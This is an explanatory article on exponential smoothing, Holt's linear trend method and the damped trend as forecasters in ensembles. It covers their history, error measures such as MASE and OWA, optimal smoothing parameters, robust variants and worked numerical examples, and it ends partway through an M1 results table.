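# Exponential smoothing and Holt's linear trend method as base forecasters in ensembles, and when simple methods suffice

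## Time series, forecast errors and ensembles

Exponential smoothing is a family of methods for forecasting a time series, meaning a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales. The simplest method forecasts with a running average that gives recent observations more weight than old ones. Holt's linear trend method adds a running estimate of growth. Both need only a few arithmetic operations per new observation, so a computer can run dozens of copies with different settings on the same series and merge their forecasts into one, called an ensemble or a combination.

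Simple forecasters such as exponential smoothing and Holt's linear trend method raise two questions: what they contribute to an ensemble, and when, alone or combined, they match models that take far more work to build and computation to run. The answers depend in part on the error measure, because the usual measures can rank the same two forecasts differently.

### Submarines, spare parts and paint

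Gardner (2006), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces the method to 1944, when Robert G. Brown, an analyst for the US Navy, developed a model for tracking submarines. It ran on a mechanical computing device that estimated the target's velocity and the angle at which a destroyer should fire its depth charges. In the early 1950s Brown adapted the method to data that arrive in separate periods and used it to forecast demand for spare parts. It needed less stored data than an ordinary moving average, so the Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems. Brown presented the work at a conference in 1956 and turned the talk into a book in 1959. The International Institute of Forecasters' obituary, *Robert G Brown 1923–2013* (2013), calls him the father of exponential smoothing.

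The Navy also funded Charles Holt, who worked independently of Brown. In a 1957 memorandum, Holt described a method that treated trends similarly to Brown's but handled seasonal patterns quite differently. According to *Charles Holt's report on exponentially weighted moving averages* (2004), forecasters cited the memorandum widely although the full version remained unpublished. A journal reprinted it in 2004 (Holt, 2004).

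The seasonal version is usually called Holt–Winters, after Peter Winters, who extended Holt's earlier models and tested them on real sales. *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* (Winters, 1960) describes firms that needed new forecasts every week or month for tens of thousands of products, when storage and computing were expensive. The method used only each product's past sales, with no information about prices, advertising or competitors, and its simplest version stored one number per product between forecasts. Winters reasoned that a model of buyers' behaviour would have to be developed separately for each application and would probably lose the speed and low cost that made the method useful.

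### Level, trend and season

Forecasters commonly describe a series by its level, trend and seasonality. The level is the current underlying value without random noise, and the trend is the current change in that value per period. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats every *m* periods. For a yearly cycle, *m* is 12 for monthly data and 4 for quarterly data. The horizon, *h*, is the number of periods ahead being forecast.

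Seasonal patterns can obscure the other components. A toy shop's sales fall every January, and a method that doesn't account for seasonality will treat the fall as a decline. Seasonal adjustment removes the pattern before forecasting. The multiplicative form divides each observation by a factor for its month, which suits series whose seasonal swings grow with their level. If December sales are usually 1.5 times those of the average month, December sales of 300 become 200. The additive form subtracts a fixed amount for each month instead. Winters estimated starting factors by dividing each month's sales by the average for its year, after allowing for trend. He then averaged the ratios for each calendar month across years and scaled the twelve results to sum to twelve, so that the adjustment would not shift the series' overall level.

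Any serious method should beat a few simple benchmarks. The naive forecast repeats the last observation, so if the shop sold 300 in December, the forecast for January is 300. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the observation from one cycle earlier, so next January gets last January's figure. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, shows that no method does better than the seasonal naive forecast when each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus random noise. Naive2 is the naive forecast applied after seasonal adjustment. If December's adjusted figure is 200 and January's seasonal factor is 0.8, the forecast for January is 200 times 0.8, or 160.

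### Training and test periods

A method that fits the past closely may still forecast badly, since with enough adjustable settings it can fit the noise. The standard check is to split the series in two, choose settings and starting values on the earlier part (the training period), and measure errors on the later part (the test period). The forecaster can forecast the whole test period from a single starting point, or move the starting point forward one step at a time and always forecast the same distance ahead. The M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, used a single starting point. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) lists the M4 test periods as 6 years for yearly series, 8 quarters for quarterly series and 18 months for monthly series.

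In 1960 Winters tested his exponential smoothing method on three series: sales of a cooking utensil, sales of paint in one colour and can size, and the number of cellars dug for prefabricated houses. He used the first two or three years of each to set starting values, then worked through the rest "by pretending that the future was unknown". On the cooking utensil, the standard deviation of the forecast errors was 479, against 512 for a conventional method that multiplied the past year's average by a seasonal factor. But Winters had picked the smoothing weights by trying many combinations on those same test months, so part of that 6 percent gain comes from hindsight. With one set of weights shared by all three series, his method still beat the conventional one on each, by about 12 percent on paint and 2 to 4 percent on the other two. Those weights also came from a search over the test data,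 whereas a stricter test would choose them using the training period alone.

### Six measures of error

The actual value in period *t* is $y_t$, its forecast is $\hat{y}_t$ and the error is $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. The training period has *n* observations, and the sums in the first four formulas run over the *h* test periods.

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{h}\sum |e_t| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{h}\sum e_t^2}$$

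$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{h}\sum \frac{|e_t|}{|y_t|} \qquad \text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{h}\sum \frac{2|e_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|}$$

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

The forecast error measures are mean absolute error, root mean squared error, mean absolute percentage error, its "symmetric" variant, mean absolute scaled error and overall weighted average.

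Suppose a product without seasonality sold 100, 104, 102, 108 and 110 units in five training months, then 112 and 120 in two test months. One forecaster assumes growth of three units a month and predicts 113 and 116. The naive method predicts 110 for both months, and so does Naive2, because there is no seasonality to remove. The absolute month-to-month changes in the training period were 4, 2, 6 and 2, and their average, 3.5, is the divisor for MASE.

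| Measure | Growth forecast (113, 116) | Naive forecast (110, 110) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| RMSE | 2.92 | 7.21 |
| MAPE | 2.11% | 5.06% |
| sMAPE | 2.14% | 5.25% |
| MASE | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| OWA | 0.41 | 1.00 |

MAE and RMSE are in the units of the series, so averaging them over a range of products lets the best sellers dominate. Percentage errors avoid this but break down when the true values are near zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) examines three real series. Two of them, monthly lubricant sales and Disney stock returns, contain exact zeros, and dividing by those zeros gave infinite or undefined scores. Despite its name, the symmetric percentage error penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. When the true value is 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5 percent and a forecast of 110 scores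 9.5 percent.

Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE as the remedy. It divides by the mean absolute error of the naive method (or the seasonal naive method, where *m* is above one) over the training period. This divisor is zero only if the training values never change from one cycle to the next. The naive forecast in the table has a MASE of 1.71, not 1, because the divisor uses only forecasts one month ahead, while the test also includes a forecast two months ahead. A MASE above 1 at a long horizon therefore does not show that a method did worse than the naive one.

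OWA removes this difficulty by dividing a method's scores by Naive2's scores on the same test, so Naive2 always gets 1. The organisers of M4 judged point forecasts by OWA, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. In a contest over many series, sMAPE and MASE are averaged across the series before being divided by Naive2's averages.

### Why the choice of measure can reverse a ranking

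The growth forecast is the best on every measure in the table, but different measures can rank forecasts differently. For example, if a product's daily sales are equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 14, the median is 2 and the mean is 4. Always forecasting 2 gives an average absolute error of 3.2 and an average squared error of 30. Always forecasting 4 gives 4.0 and 26, so the median is the better forecast under absolute error and the mean is better under squared error.

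The median minimizes total absolute error. Raising a forecast by a small step increases the absolute error by that step for every outcome below the forecast and reduces it by the same step for every outcome above, so the total stops falling when equally many outcomes lie on either side. Under squared error, the effect of a small step is proportional to each outcome's distance from the forecast, so the total is lowest at the mean, where the distances above and below balance. The mean and median coincide on symmetric data, but sales of slow-moving products are far from symmetric, with many small values and a few large ones.

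Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a forecaster with no skill can beat a well-informed one when the error measure doesn't suit the forecast. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scored several forecasters. A "statistician", who knew the process that generated the data, forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" with no skill always forecast 0.05. The statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). The distribution was skewed, with a median less than half its mean, so a constant near zero did slightly better than the mean on absolute error. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median instead had an absolute error of 0.86.

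This matters in practice because different people use different measures. Gneiting found squared error the most popular in academic journals, while in a 2007 survey of businesses that he cites, 44 percent used absolute percentage error and 9 percent squared error. He advises either announcing the measure in advance or asking for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and scoring it with a measure suited to that quantity. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) repeats the advice for forecasts of violence. Exponential smoothing can easily be tuned for one measure and scored by another. A forecaster who chooses the settings to minimise squared errors, as Winters did, is aiming at the mean, but a contest scored by MASE rewards forecasts of the median.

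### Base forecasters and their weights

An ensemble combines the forecasts of individual methods called base forecasters, which some authors call experts or elementary predictors. Any forecasting method can serve, but two families of statistical model are used very often, both within ensembles and as competing methods. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models replace the series with its changes from period to period, repeating this as needed to remove the trend. They then forecast those changes from their own past values and from past forecast errors. ETS (error, trend and seasonality) models are the statistical models that underlie exponential smoothing, and they give a range of likely outcomes as well as a single forecast. They resolved an old complaint, recorded by Gardner, that exponential smoothing was either a special case of ARIMA or a rule of thumb with no statistical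 basis.

An ensemble usually takes a weighted average of its *K* base forecasts:

$$\hat{y}_t = w_1\hat{y}_{1,t} + w_2\hat{y}_{2,t} + \dots + w_K\hat{y}_{K,t}$$

The weights are convex if none is negative and they sum to one. The combined forecast then always lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts, which protects against wild results but is a limitation when the actual value falls outside that range. In the example above, sales in the first test month were 112, and the forecasts were 113 and 110. Putting two thirds of the weight on 113 and one third on 110 would have given exactly 112. In the second month, sales were 120 and the forecasts were 116 and 110, so no convex weights could have produced a forecast above 116.

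Averaging helps most when the base forecasters miss in different directions. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, likewise say that a combination is more useful when its members' errors are not highly correlated. They also consider exponential smoothing and other simple methods useful in an ensemble alongside more sophisticated ones, because simple methods are robust and less prone than complex models to fitting noise. Averaging dozens of copies of one smoothing method may help less, because they all work from the same past values and may well be wrong together.

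## Simple exponential smoothing

Copies of simple exponential smoothing (SES) differ mainly in one number, the smoothing parameter α, which lies between 0 and 1. After each observation $y_t$, the method mixes the observation with the old estimate of the level to get a new one:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

The new level $\ell_t$ is the forecast for the next period. *Some Observations on Adaptive Forecasting* (1964) describes it as a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous level. The previous level summarises all the earlier data.

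The forecast for period *t* was $\ell_{t-1}$, and the error was therefore $e_t = y_t - \ell_{t-1}$. Rearranging the update gives its error-correction form:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha e_t$$

The level moves by a fraction α of the latest error. Suppose a product sells 10, 12, 13 and 16 units in four successive months, and the forecaster uses α = 0.5 and a starting level of 10.

| Month | Forecast | Sales | Error | New level |
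|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 14 |

The forecast for month 5 is 14.

### Geometric weights

Substituting the formula for $\ell_{t-1}$ into the update, then the formula for $\ell_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start, shows how much each observation counts:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + \alpha(1-\alpha)y_{t-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2 y_{t-2} + \dots + \alpha(1-\alpha)^{t-1}y_1 + (1-\alpha)^t \ell_0$$

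Each observation's weight is 1 − α times the weight of the next observation in time, and all the weights, including the one on the starting level $\ell_0$, sum to one. In the example, the forecast of 14 is half of 16, plus a quarter of 13, an eighth of 12, a sixteenth of the first month's 10 and a sixteenth of the starting level.

Grabocka, in *Time-series Forecasting*, a set of lecture slides, places SES between the "extreme recentivism" of the naive forecast and the "extreme nostalgia" of a plain average over the whole past. The weights for four values of α show the range:

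| Observation | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| One period earlier | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| Two periods earlier | 0.128 | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.032 |
| Three periods earlier | 0.102 | 0.086 | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| Four periods earlier | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Everything older | 0.328 | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

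At α = 1 the method becomes the naive forecast, and at α = 0 the level never moves from its starting value.

### Flat forecasts and growing series

SES gives the same forecast for every future period. In the example, it predicts 14 for months 5, 6 and 20. It doesn't estimate trend or seasonality, so nothing moves the forecast up or down from the current level. The update rule gives the same result, because using the forecast in place of the missing month 5 value makes the error zero and leaves the level at 14.

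On a growing series, this makes the forecasts too low. If sales continue to rise by two units a month, to 18, 20 and 22, the forecasts will be 14, 16 and 18, each four units short. When a series grows by *g* each period, the error settles at *g*/α, because the correction αe then equals *g* and the level rises as fast as the series without catching up. With α = 0.2, the shortfall in the sales example would be ten units. Each extra period ahead adds another *g* to the error, because the forecast is flat while the series keeps rising.

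A larger α shortens the lag but lets more random noise into the forecast, and even the naive forecast (α = 1) is one step behind. Holt's method deals with the lag by estimating the trend separately. SES is the special case in which that trend is always zero.

### When exponential weights are the best weights

In 1956 the economist Milton Friedman suggested that people forecast their income with an average of this kind. John Muth then worked backwards to find a series for which such forecasts would be optimal. His answer, in *Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighted Forecasts* (1960), is a series with two kinds of random change, one permanent and one lasting a single period:

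$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t \qquad\qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

The true level $\mu_t$ is a random walk that moves by an unpredictable amount $\eta_t$ each period. The forecaster observes this level plus noise $\varepsilon_t$. Both $\eta_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the past. With the right α, SES has the lowest mean squared error of any forecast that is a weighted sum of past observations. If $\eta_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are also normally distributed, no other forecast has a lower mean squared error.

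This model also justifies the flat forecast. Future moves in the level are as likely to be up as down, so today's estimate of the level is the best forecast for both next month and next year. But the uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon, because each extra period adds another unpredictable move.

Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, shows in a few lines that Muth's series is an ARIMA process. The change from one period to the next is $\eta_t + \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}$. Two consecutive changes share a noise term with opposite signs, so a month that is high by chance produces a rise and then a fall. Changes further apart have nothing in common. This is the pattern of an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, which takes differences once and uses one past error and no past changes:

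$$y_t - y_{t-1} = e_t - (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$$

The SES errors satisfy this equation on any data because it follows from the update rule. Muth's series is special because the errors at the best α are uncorrelated, so past errors offer no further help in predicting the next one.

The best α depends only on *q*, the variance of the level's moves divided by the variance of the noise. To find it, let *d* be the gap between the true level and the estimate after an update. The next forecast error is *d* + η + ε, and the update removes a fraction α of it, which leaves a new gap of (1 − α)(*d* + η) − αε. With all variances measured in units of the noise variance, the variance *V* of the gap settles where

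$$V = (1-\alpha)^2(V+q) + \alpha^2$$

The mean squared error (MSE) one step ahead is *V* + *q* + 1, the combined variance of the gap, the next move and the next noise term. Solving for *V* gives

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{q+2\alpha}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

This is smallest where $\alpha^2 + q\alpha - q = 0$, so the best value is

$$\alpha = \frac{-q+\sqrt{q^2+4q}}{2}$$

When the level hardly moves, *q* and α are both close to zero, and the forecast averages many past observations. When the level's moves are much larger than the noise, α is close to 1 and the forecast depends almost entirely on the latest observation.

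### How little precision α needs

If the level's moves and the noise have equal variance, *q* is 1, the best α is 0.618 and the MSE is 2.618 noise variances. Using α = 0.5 instead raises it to 2.667, an increase of 2 percent, and α = 0.8 raises it to 2.708, or 3 percent. Only a value as far off as 0.2 does real damage, with an MSE of 3.889. The same formula gives the results for other ratios:

| *q* | Best α | Lowest MSE | MSE at α = 0.2 | MSE at α = 0.5 | MSE at α = 0.8 |
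|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 1.105 | 1.139 | 1.347 | 1.677 |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 1.370 | 1.389 | 1.467 | 1.771 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 2.618 | 3.889 | 2.667 | 2.708 |
| 10 | 0.916 | 11.916 | 28.889 | 14.667 | 12.083 |

In every row, at least one of the three values comes within about 3 percent of the lowest possible error. For any *q* of 0.01 or more, the best of the three is never more than 5 percent above it. A coarse grid therefore loses little accuracy, and a few well-spaced copies of SES give an ensemble nearly everything the method can do. A copy with a smoothing parameter of 0.55 would add almost nothing to one at 0.5. The calculation assumes Muth's model and a long series, so it only suggests how a coarse grid would perform on real sales. Experiments on coarse parameter search test that performance directly.

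The table also shows the risk of using one fixed α for every series. *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* says α typically ranges from about 0.1 to 0.3 in practice. Those values are best when *q* is between about 0.01 and 0.13, which means the noise is much larger than the moves in the level. On a series where the noise and the moves are equal in size, α = 0.1 gives an MSE of 6.3, more than twice the minimum.

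### Do real series behave this way?

Ledolter and Box (1976) proved in *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures* that Brown's exponential smoothing methods are optimal only for a narrow set of ARIMA processes, and they found no reason why those processes should be more common than others. They also objected to Brown's advice to choose the smoothing constant from a fixed range, which for SES amounts to an α between 0.1 and 0.3, because neither theory nor the series they had studied supported that range.

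Their main example was the daily closing price of IBM shares. Brown had fitted quadratic curves with a preset constant, and his one-day-ahead forecasts had a mean squared error of 187. Ledolter and Box identified an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with a coefficient near zero, which is SES with α close to 1, and its mean squared error was 92. So the example is evidence against preset constants and unnecessary quadratic curves, but SES with a fitted α did well.

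Gardner collects evidence that SES also works on many series that Muth's model does not describe, including series from several common ARIMA processes. One explanation is the aggregation of economic data. Rosanna and Seater found that summing or averaging frequent measurements into monthly or yearly figures destroys much of the information about the underlying process, and that the resulting series often looks like an ARIMA(0,1,1), whatever the original process was.

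Another explanation is that a more flexible method can go wrong in more ways. In a simulation that Gardner cites, Hyndman generated series from an ARIMA(0,1,1) process and used a standard statistical criterion to choose among a few ARIMA models. The correct model was among the candidates, but the chosen models forecast significantly worse than SES because the criterion often picked a wrong one. The test favoured SES, whose model had generated the data, but it shows that searching among models can make forecasts less accurate even when the right model is available.

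### Fitting α and setting the starting level

Nobody knows *q* for a real series, so forecasters usually run the method through the training period with many values of α and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared one-step errors. On the four months of sales above, the sum is 36.6 for α = 0.2, 24 for α = 0.5 and 14 for α = 1, so the search would select α = 1, which is the naive forecast. Four observations are far too few to rely on, but this result is typical of a growing series. A high α reduces the lag, so the search tends to select one even when a lower α would suit the noise better.

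The online textbook chapter *Exponential Smoothing* applies SES to a more suitable series, a cow's temperature on 75 consecutive mornings. The fitted α is 0.205. If Muth's model held, the variance of the level's changes would be about 5 percent of the noise variance. SES was refitted each day to forecast one morning ahead, starting after the first ten mornings. Its MASE was 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the naive forecast and 1.01 for the average of all past mornings.

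Johnston and Boylan argued that α should not exceed 0.5, but Gardner points out that they did not reconcile this limit with the many series on which a higher value is optimal. He sees no excuse for arbitrary values now that spreadsheets have built-in search tools. He also cites a comparison on 261 telecommunications series in which refitting α for each forecast worked better than fitting it once.

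The choice of starting level is important only when the series is short or α is small. Its weight after *t* observations is $(1-\alpha)^t$, so after ten observations it is 0.1 percent for α = 0.5, 11 percent for α = 0.2, and 60 percent for α = 0.05. Common choices are the first observation or the average of the first few. Software can also estimate the starting level together with α.

Makridakis and Hibon used the series from the M1 competition, an early contest between forecasting methods, to test how much these decisions matter. Gardner reports that they tried several kinds of starting value, including zero, and fitted the parameters by many criteria, including squared, absolute and percentage errors. Average accuracy on the test periods hardly changed. They warned that this result applies to automatic forecasting of large collections and may not hold for individual series, especially those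 with large outliers.

### What one outlier does

Suppose sales stay at 14, but a clerk once enters 54 by mistake. With α = 0.5, the level jumps by half the error, and the next four forecasts are 34, 24, 19 and 16.5. With α = 0.2, they are 22, 20.4, 19.1 and 18.1. The smaller α gives a smaller jump and a slower recovery. Whatever α is, the excess over 14 in the later forecasts eventually adds up to 40, the size of the mistake.

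The squares of those excesses do depend on α, adding up to 533 for α = 0.5 and 178 for α = 0.2. A search that minimises squared errors will therefore tend to choose a lower α when the training data contain outliers. The lower α also makes forecasts worse in periods without outliers, because the method then follows real changes too slowly.

A lasting change in the level looks the same as a typing error at first, but a higher α would help here, not the lower one that helps after a typing error. If sales have moved to 54, the forecast errors with α = 0.5 are 40, 20, 10 and 5. *Adaptive Exponential Smoothing* describes such a run of exponentially shrinking errors after a large shift.

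Several researchers have tried to let α change over time. Gardner found no credible evidence for such schemes in 1985 and only one convincing case by the time of his later review, a method by Taylor that recalculates α each period:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+\exp(a + bV_t)}$$

Here $V_t$ can be the latest squared error, and the forecaster fits *a* and *b* to the data. A negative *b* makes α rise after a large error, which suits series whose level shifts, while a positive *b* makes α fall, which suits series with outliers. Taylor compared this method with other versions of exponential smoothing on 25,704 one-month-ahead forecasts. It had the lowest mean absolute percentage error, but its lead was less clear on some other measures.

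Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, lets *q* in Muth's model vary over time, so the rate at which old data lose weight varies too. But the computation runs a thousand or more filters in parallel, which loses much of the simplicity of SES.

### A robust version

Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust forecasting with exponential and holt-winters smoothing*, keep the usual update but clean each observation first. Let $\hat\sigma_t$ be a running estimate of the typical size of the forecast errors. An observation within $2\hat\sigma_t$ of its forecast stays as it is. Anything further away moves to the nearer limit:

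$$y_t^* = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } |e_t| < 2\hat\sigma_t \\ \hat{y}_t + 2\hat\sigma_t & \text{if } e_t \ge 2\hat\sigma_t \\ \hat{y}_t - 2\hat\sigma_t & \text{if } e_t \le -2\hat\sigma_t \end{cases}$$

The update then uses $y_t^*$ in place of $y_t$. If the forecast is 14 and $\hat\sigma_t$ is 2, the mistaken entry of 54 is replaced by 18. With α = 0.5, the next forecast is 16, compared with 34 for ordinary SES.

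The cleaning works only if outliers cannot inflate $\hat\sigma_t$, since a large estimate would let the next outlier through. Gelper and colleagues therefore cap the effect of any single error, which with their settings can raise the estimate by at most 14 percent. They apply a similar cap when choosing α, so all errors beyond a certain size count equally. They also start from the median of the first few observations instead of the mean.

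Their simulations used Holt's method rather than plain SES, but the cleaning step is the same. For each setting, they generated 1,000 series from a model like Muth's but with a changing trend, fitted the methods to the first 100 observations and forecast the next one. In the settings with outliers, they replaced an average of 5 percent of the noise terms in the first 100 observations with much larger ones. The table gives the mean squared errors of the one-step-ahead forecasts.

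| Training data | Ordinary Holt | Robust Holt |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 1.76 | 1.86 |
| Outliers in both directions | 7.00 | 2.10 |
| Outliers all upward | 32.26 | 2.21 |

The protection raises the error by about 6 percent when the data are clean and cuts it by more than 90 percent when all the outliers point upward. Part of the gain comes from the choice of α. Upward outliers lowered the average fitted α from 0.36 to 0.14 for the ordinary method, but only from 0.39 to 0.37 for the robust one. A version that cleaned the data but used an uncapped estimate of error size had a mean squared error of 16.96 with upward outliers, so the cap accounts for much of the improvement.

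Cruder cleaning can make forecasts worse. Gelper and colleagues also tried fitting a straight line to a moving window of observations and replacing any value more than two standard deviations from the line. This helped when there were outliers, though less than the robust method did. On clean data from an ARIMA process, it raised the mean squared error from 1.58 to 4.25, because the series moved in ways a straight line could not follow and the rule replaced good observations.

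They also tested a seasonal version on monthly sales of telephone extensions in part of Canada, where a price promotion had caused two extreme values just before the forecasts began. Over the next five months, the mean squared error was 2,423 for the ordinary method, 174 with the straight-line cleaning and 37 for the robust method. The gain is unusually large because this is a single series whose outliers fell where they harm forecasts most.

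Gardner describes a test by Taylor on 256 seasonally adjusted series of daily supermarket sales. Taylor trimmed the lowest and highest quarters of the observations and applied SES to the rest. The forecasts were more accurate than those from several standard smoothing methods and from a version of SES that the supermarket company had developed.

Robust smoothing does worse when a surprising value starts a lasting change. Gelper and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the first few observations after a level shift as outliers. If the rise in sales from 14 to 54 lasts, the cleaned update in the example raises the next forecast by only 2 units, while ordinary SES raises it by 20.

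## Holt's linear trend method and the damped trend

With each new observation, Holt's method updates a trend $b_t$ as well as the level $\ell_t$:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}$$

The forecast for *h* periods ahead extends the current trend in a straight line:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + h\,b_t$$

The new level is a weighted average of the observation and the forecast for that period, which is the previous level plus the previous trend. The new trend is a weighted average of the latest change in the level and the previous trend. The second smoothing parameter, β, also lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight on the latest change in the level, as α sets the weight on the observation.

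For the earlier sales of 10, 12, 13 and 16 units, with α = β = 0.5, the calculation starts at the second month with a level of 12 and a trend of 2, the first observed change.

| Month | Forecast | Sales | Error | New level | New trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | 12 | | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | −1 | 13.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 15.25 | 16 | 0.75 | 15.625 | 1.9375 |

The forecast for month 7, three steps ahead, is 15.625 + 3 × 1.9375, or 21.44. SES with the same α predicted 14 for every future month.

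As with SES, the updates have an error-correction form:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+\alpha e_t \qquad\qquad b_t = b_{t-1}+\alpha\beta e_t$$

The trend moves by αβ times the error, or a quarter of the error in the example. On a series that grows at a steady rate, the errors shrink to zero, because any remaining error moves the trend towards the true growth. If the growth per period rises by *c* each period, the lag returns and the error settles at *c*/(αβ).

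Setting β = 0 keeps the trend at its starting value. If that value is zero, the trend disappears from both equations and Holt's method becomes SES. Otherwise, it becomes SES with drift, which adds the same growth every period.

### A series whose growth rate wanders

Muth's series, for which SES is optimal, has a level that follows a random walk. Holt's method suits a series whose growth rate follows a random walk too. Taking differences once removes the level and leaves the trend, and taking them again removes the trend. The error-correction equations then give

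$$(y_t-y_{t-1})-(y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}) = e_t-(2-\alpha-\alpha\beta)\,e_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,e_{t-2}$$

Holt's linear trend method is equivalent to an ARIMA(0,2,2) model, which differences the series twice and uses the last two errors. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, list this equivalence and those for several related methods. Like SES, Holt's method is optimal for a series if its forecast errors on that series are uncorrelated.

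In such a series, every change in the growth rate lasts until another change happens to offset it, so today's growth rate is the best forecast of growth both next month and in ten years. This assumption is much stronger than Muth's, and few products or populations behave that way for long.

### Short-lived trends extended too far

An observation changes Holt's *h*-step forecast by α + αβ*h* times its forecast error. With α = β = 0.5, a month that comes in 10 units above its forecast raises the next month's forecast by 7.5 units and the forecast for a year ahead by 35. SES with the same α would raise both by 5. If the error was only noise, Holt's year-ahead forecast is now far too high, and it stays too high until later errors bring the trend back down.

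In an example from the manual for the statistics program NCSS, one unusual day reverses the trend estimated by Holt's method. The program fits the method to 20 days of trading volume in Intel shares and finds α = 0.415 and β = 0.118. On the fifteenth day, volume was 21,185 against a forecast of 8,217. The published forecasts imply that this day changed the estimated trend from a fall of about 197 a day to a rise of about 439. Volume on the last day was 11,501, yet the forecasts rise by 211 a day and reach 16,029 twelve days later. Even within the 20 days, the mean squared error of the one-day forecasts (18.0 million) was larger than the variance of volume around its average (16.2 million).

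A real trend can cause the same trouble when it slows down. The online textbook chapter *Exponential Smoothing* fits Holt's method to Singapore's population up to 2007. The forecast passes 8 million by 2024, when the actual population was about 6 million. Holt's method does well one year ahead, though, with a MASE over successive starting points of 0.51, against 1.07 for SES and 0.56 for a random walk with drift, which adds the average past change to the last observation.

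### The damped trend

Gardner later recalled that he had been worried about forecasts of demand for repair and maintenance parts that were too high, an error that usually leaves a warehouse with excess stock. He and McKenzie added a damping factor φ, usually between 0 and 1, which multiplies the trend each time the method carries it forward:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+\varphi b_{t-1})$$

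$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})+(1-\beta)\,\varphi b_{t-1}$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t+(\varphi+\varphi^2+\dots+\varphi^h)\,b_t$$

With φ = 1 the damped trend method is Holt's method, and with φ = 0 it is SES. For values in between, each period ahead changes the forecast by less than the one before, and the forecasts approach a limit of $\ell_t + b_t\varphi/(1-\varphi)$. The equivalent model is usually an ARIMA(1,1,2), which differences the series only once and lets each change partly repeat the previous one.

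Damping changes the estimates as well as the forecasts. In the sales example with φ = 0.9, the forecast for month 3 is 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8, and actual sales of 13 bring the level to 13.4 and the trend to 1.6. After month 4, the level is 15.42 and the trend is 1.73. The three-step forecast is then 15.42 + (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) × 1.73 = 19.64, compared with 21.44 without damping. At longer horizons, the damped forecast levels off at about 31, whereas Holt's forecast passes 31 eight months ahead and keeps rising.

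Gardner and McKenzie, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, interpret φ as a measure of how persistent trends are. In their model, which they restate in *Why the damped trend works* (2010), the current trend continues each period with probability φ. Otherwise it ends, and a random shock starts a new one. The probability that today's trend is still running after *j* periods is therefore $\varphi^j$, and adding up these probabilities gives the multiplier in the forecast formula. With φ = 0.9, the trend lasts nine more periods on average, so the ceiling is nine periods' growth above the level.

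Gardner and McKenzie (1985) tested both methods on the 1,001 series of the M1 competition. They removed seasonality, chose each method's parameters by minimising squared one-step errors on the training data, and scored the forecasts by absolute percentage error.

| Horizon | Mean, damped | Mean, Holt | Median, damped | Median, Holt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
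| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| All | 16.2% | 18.1% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

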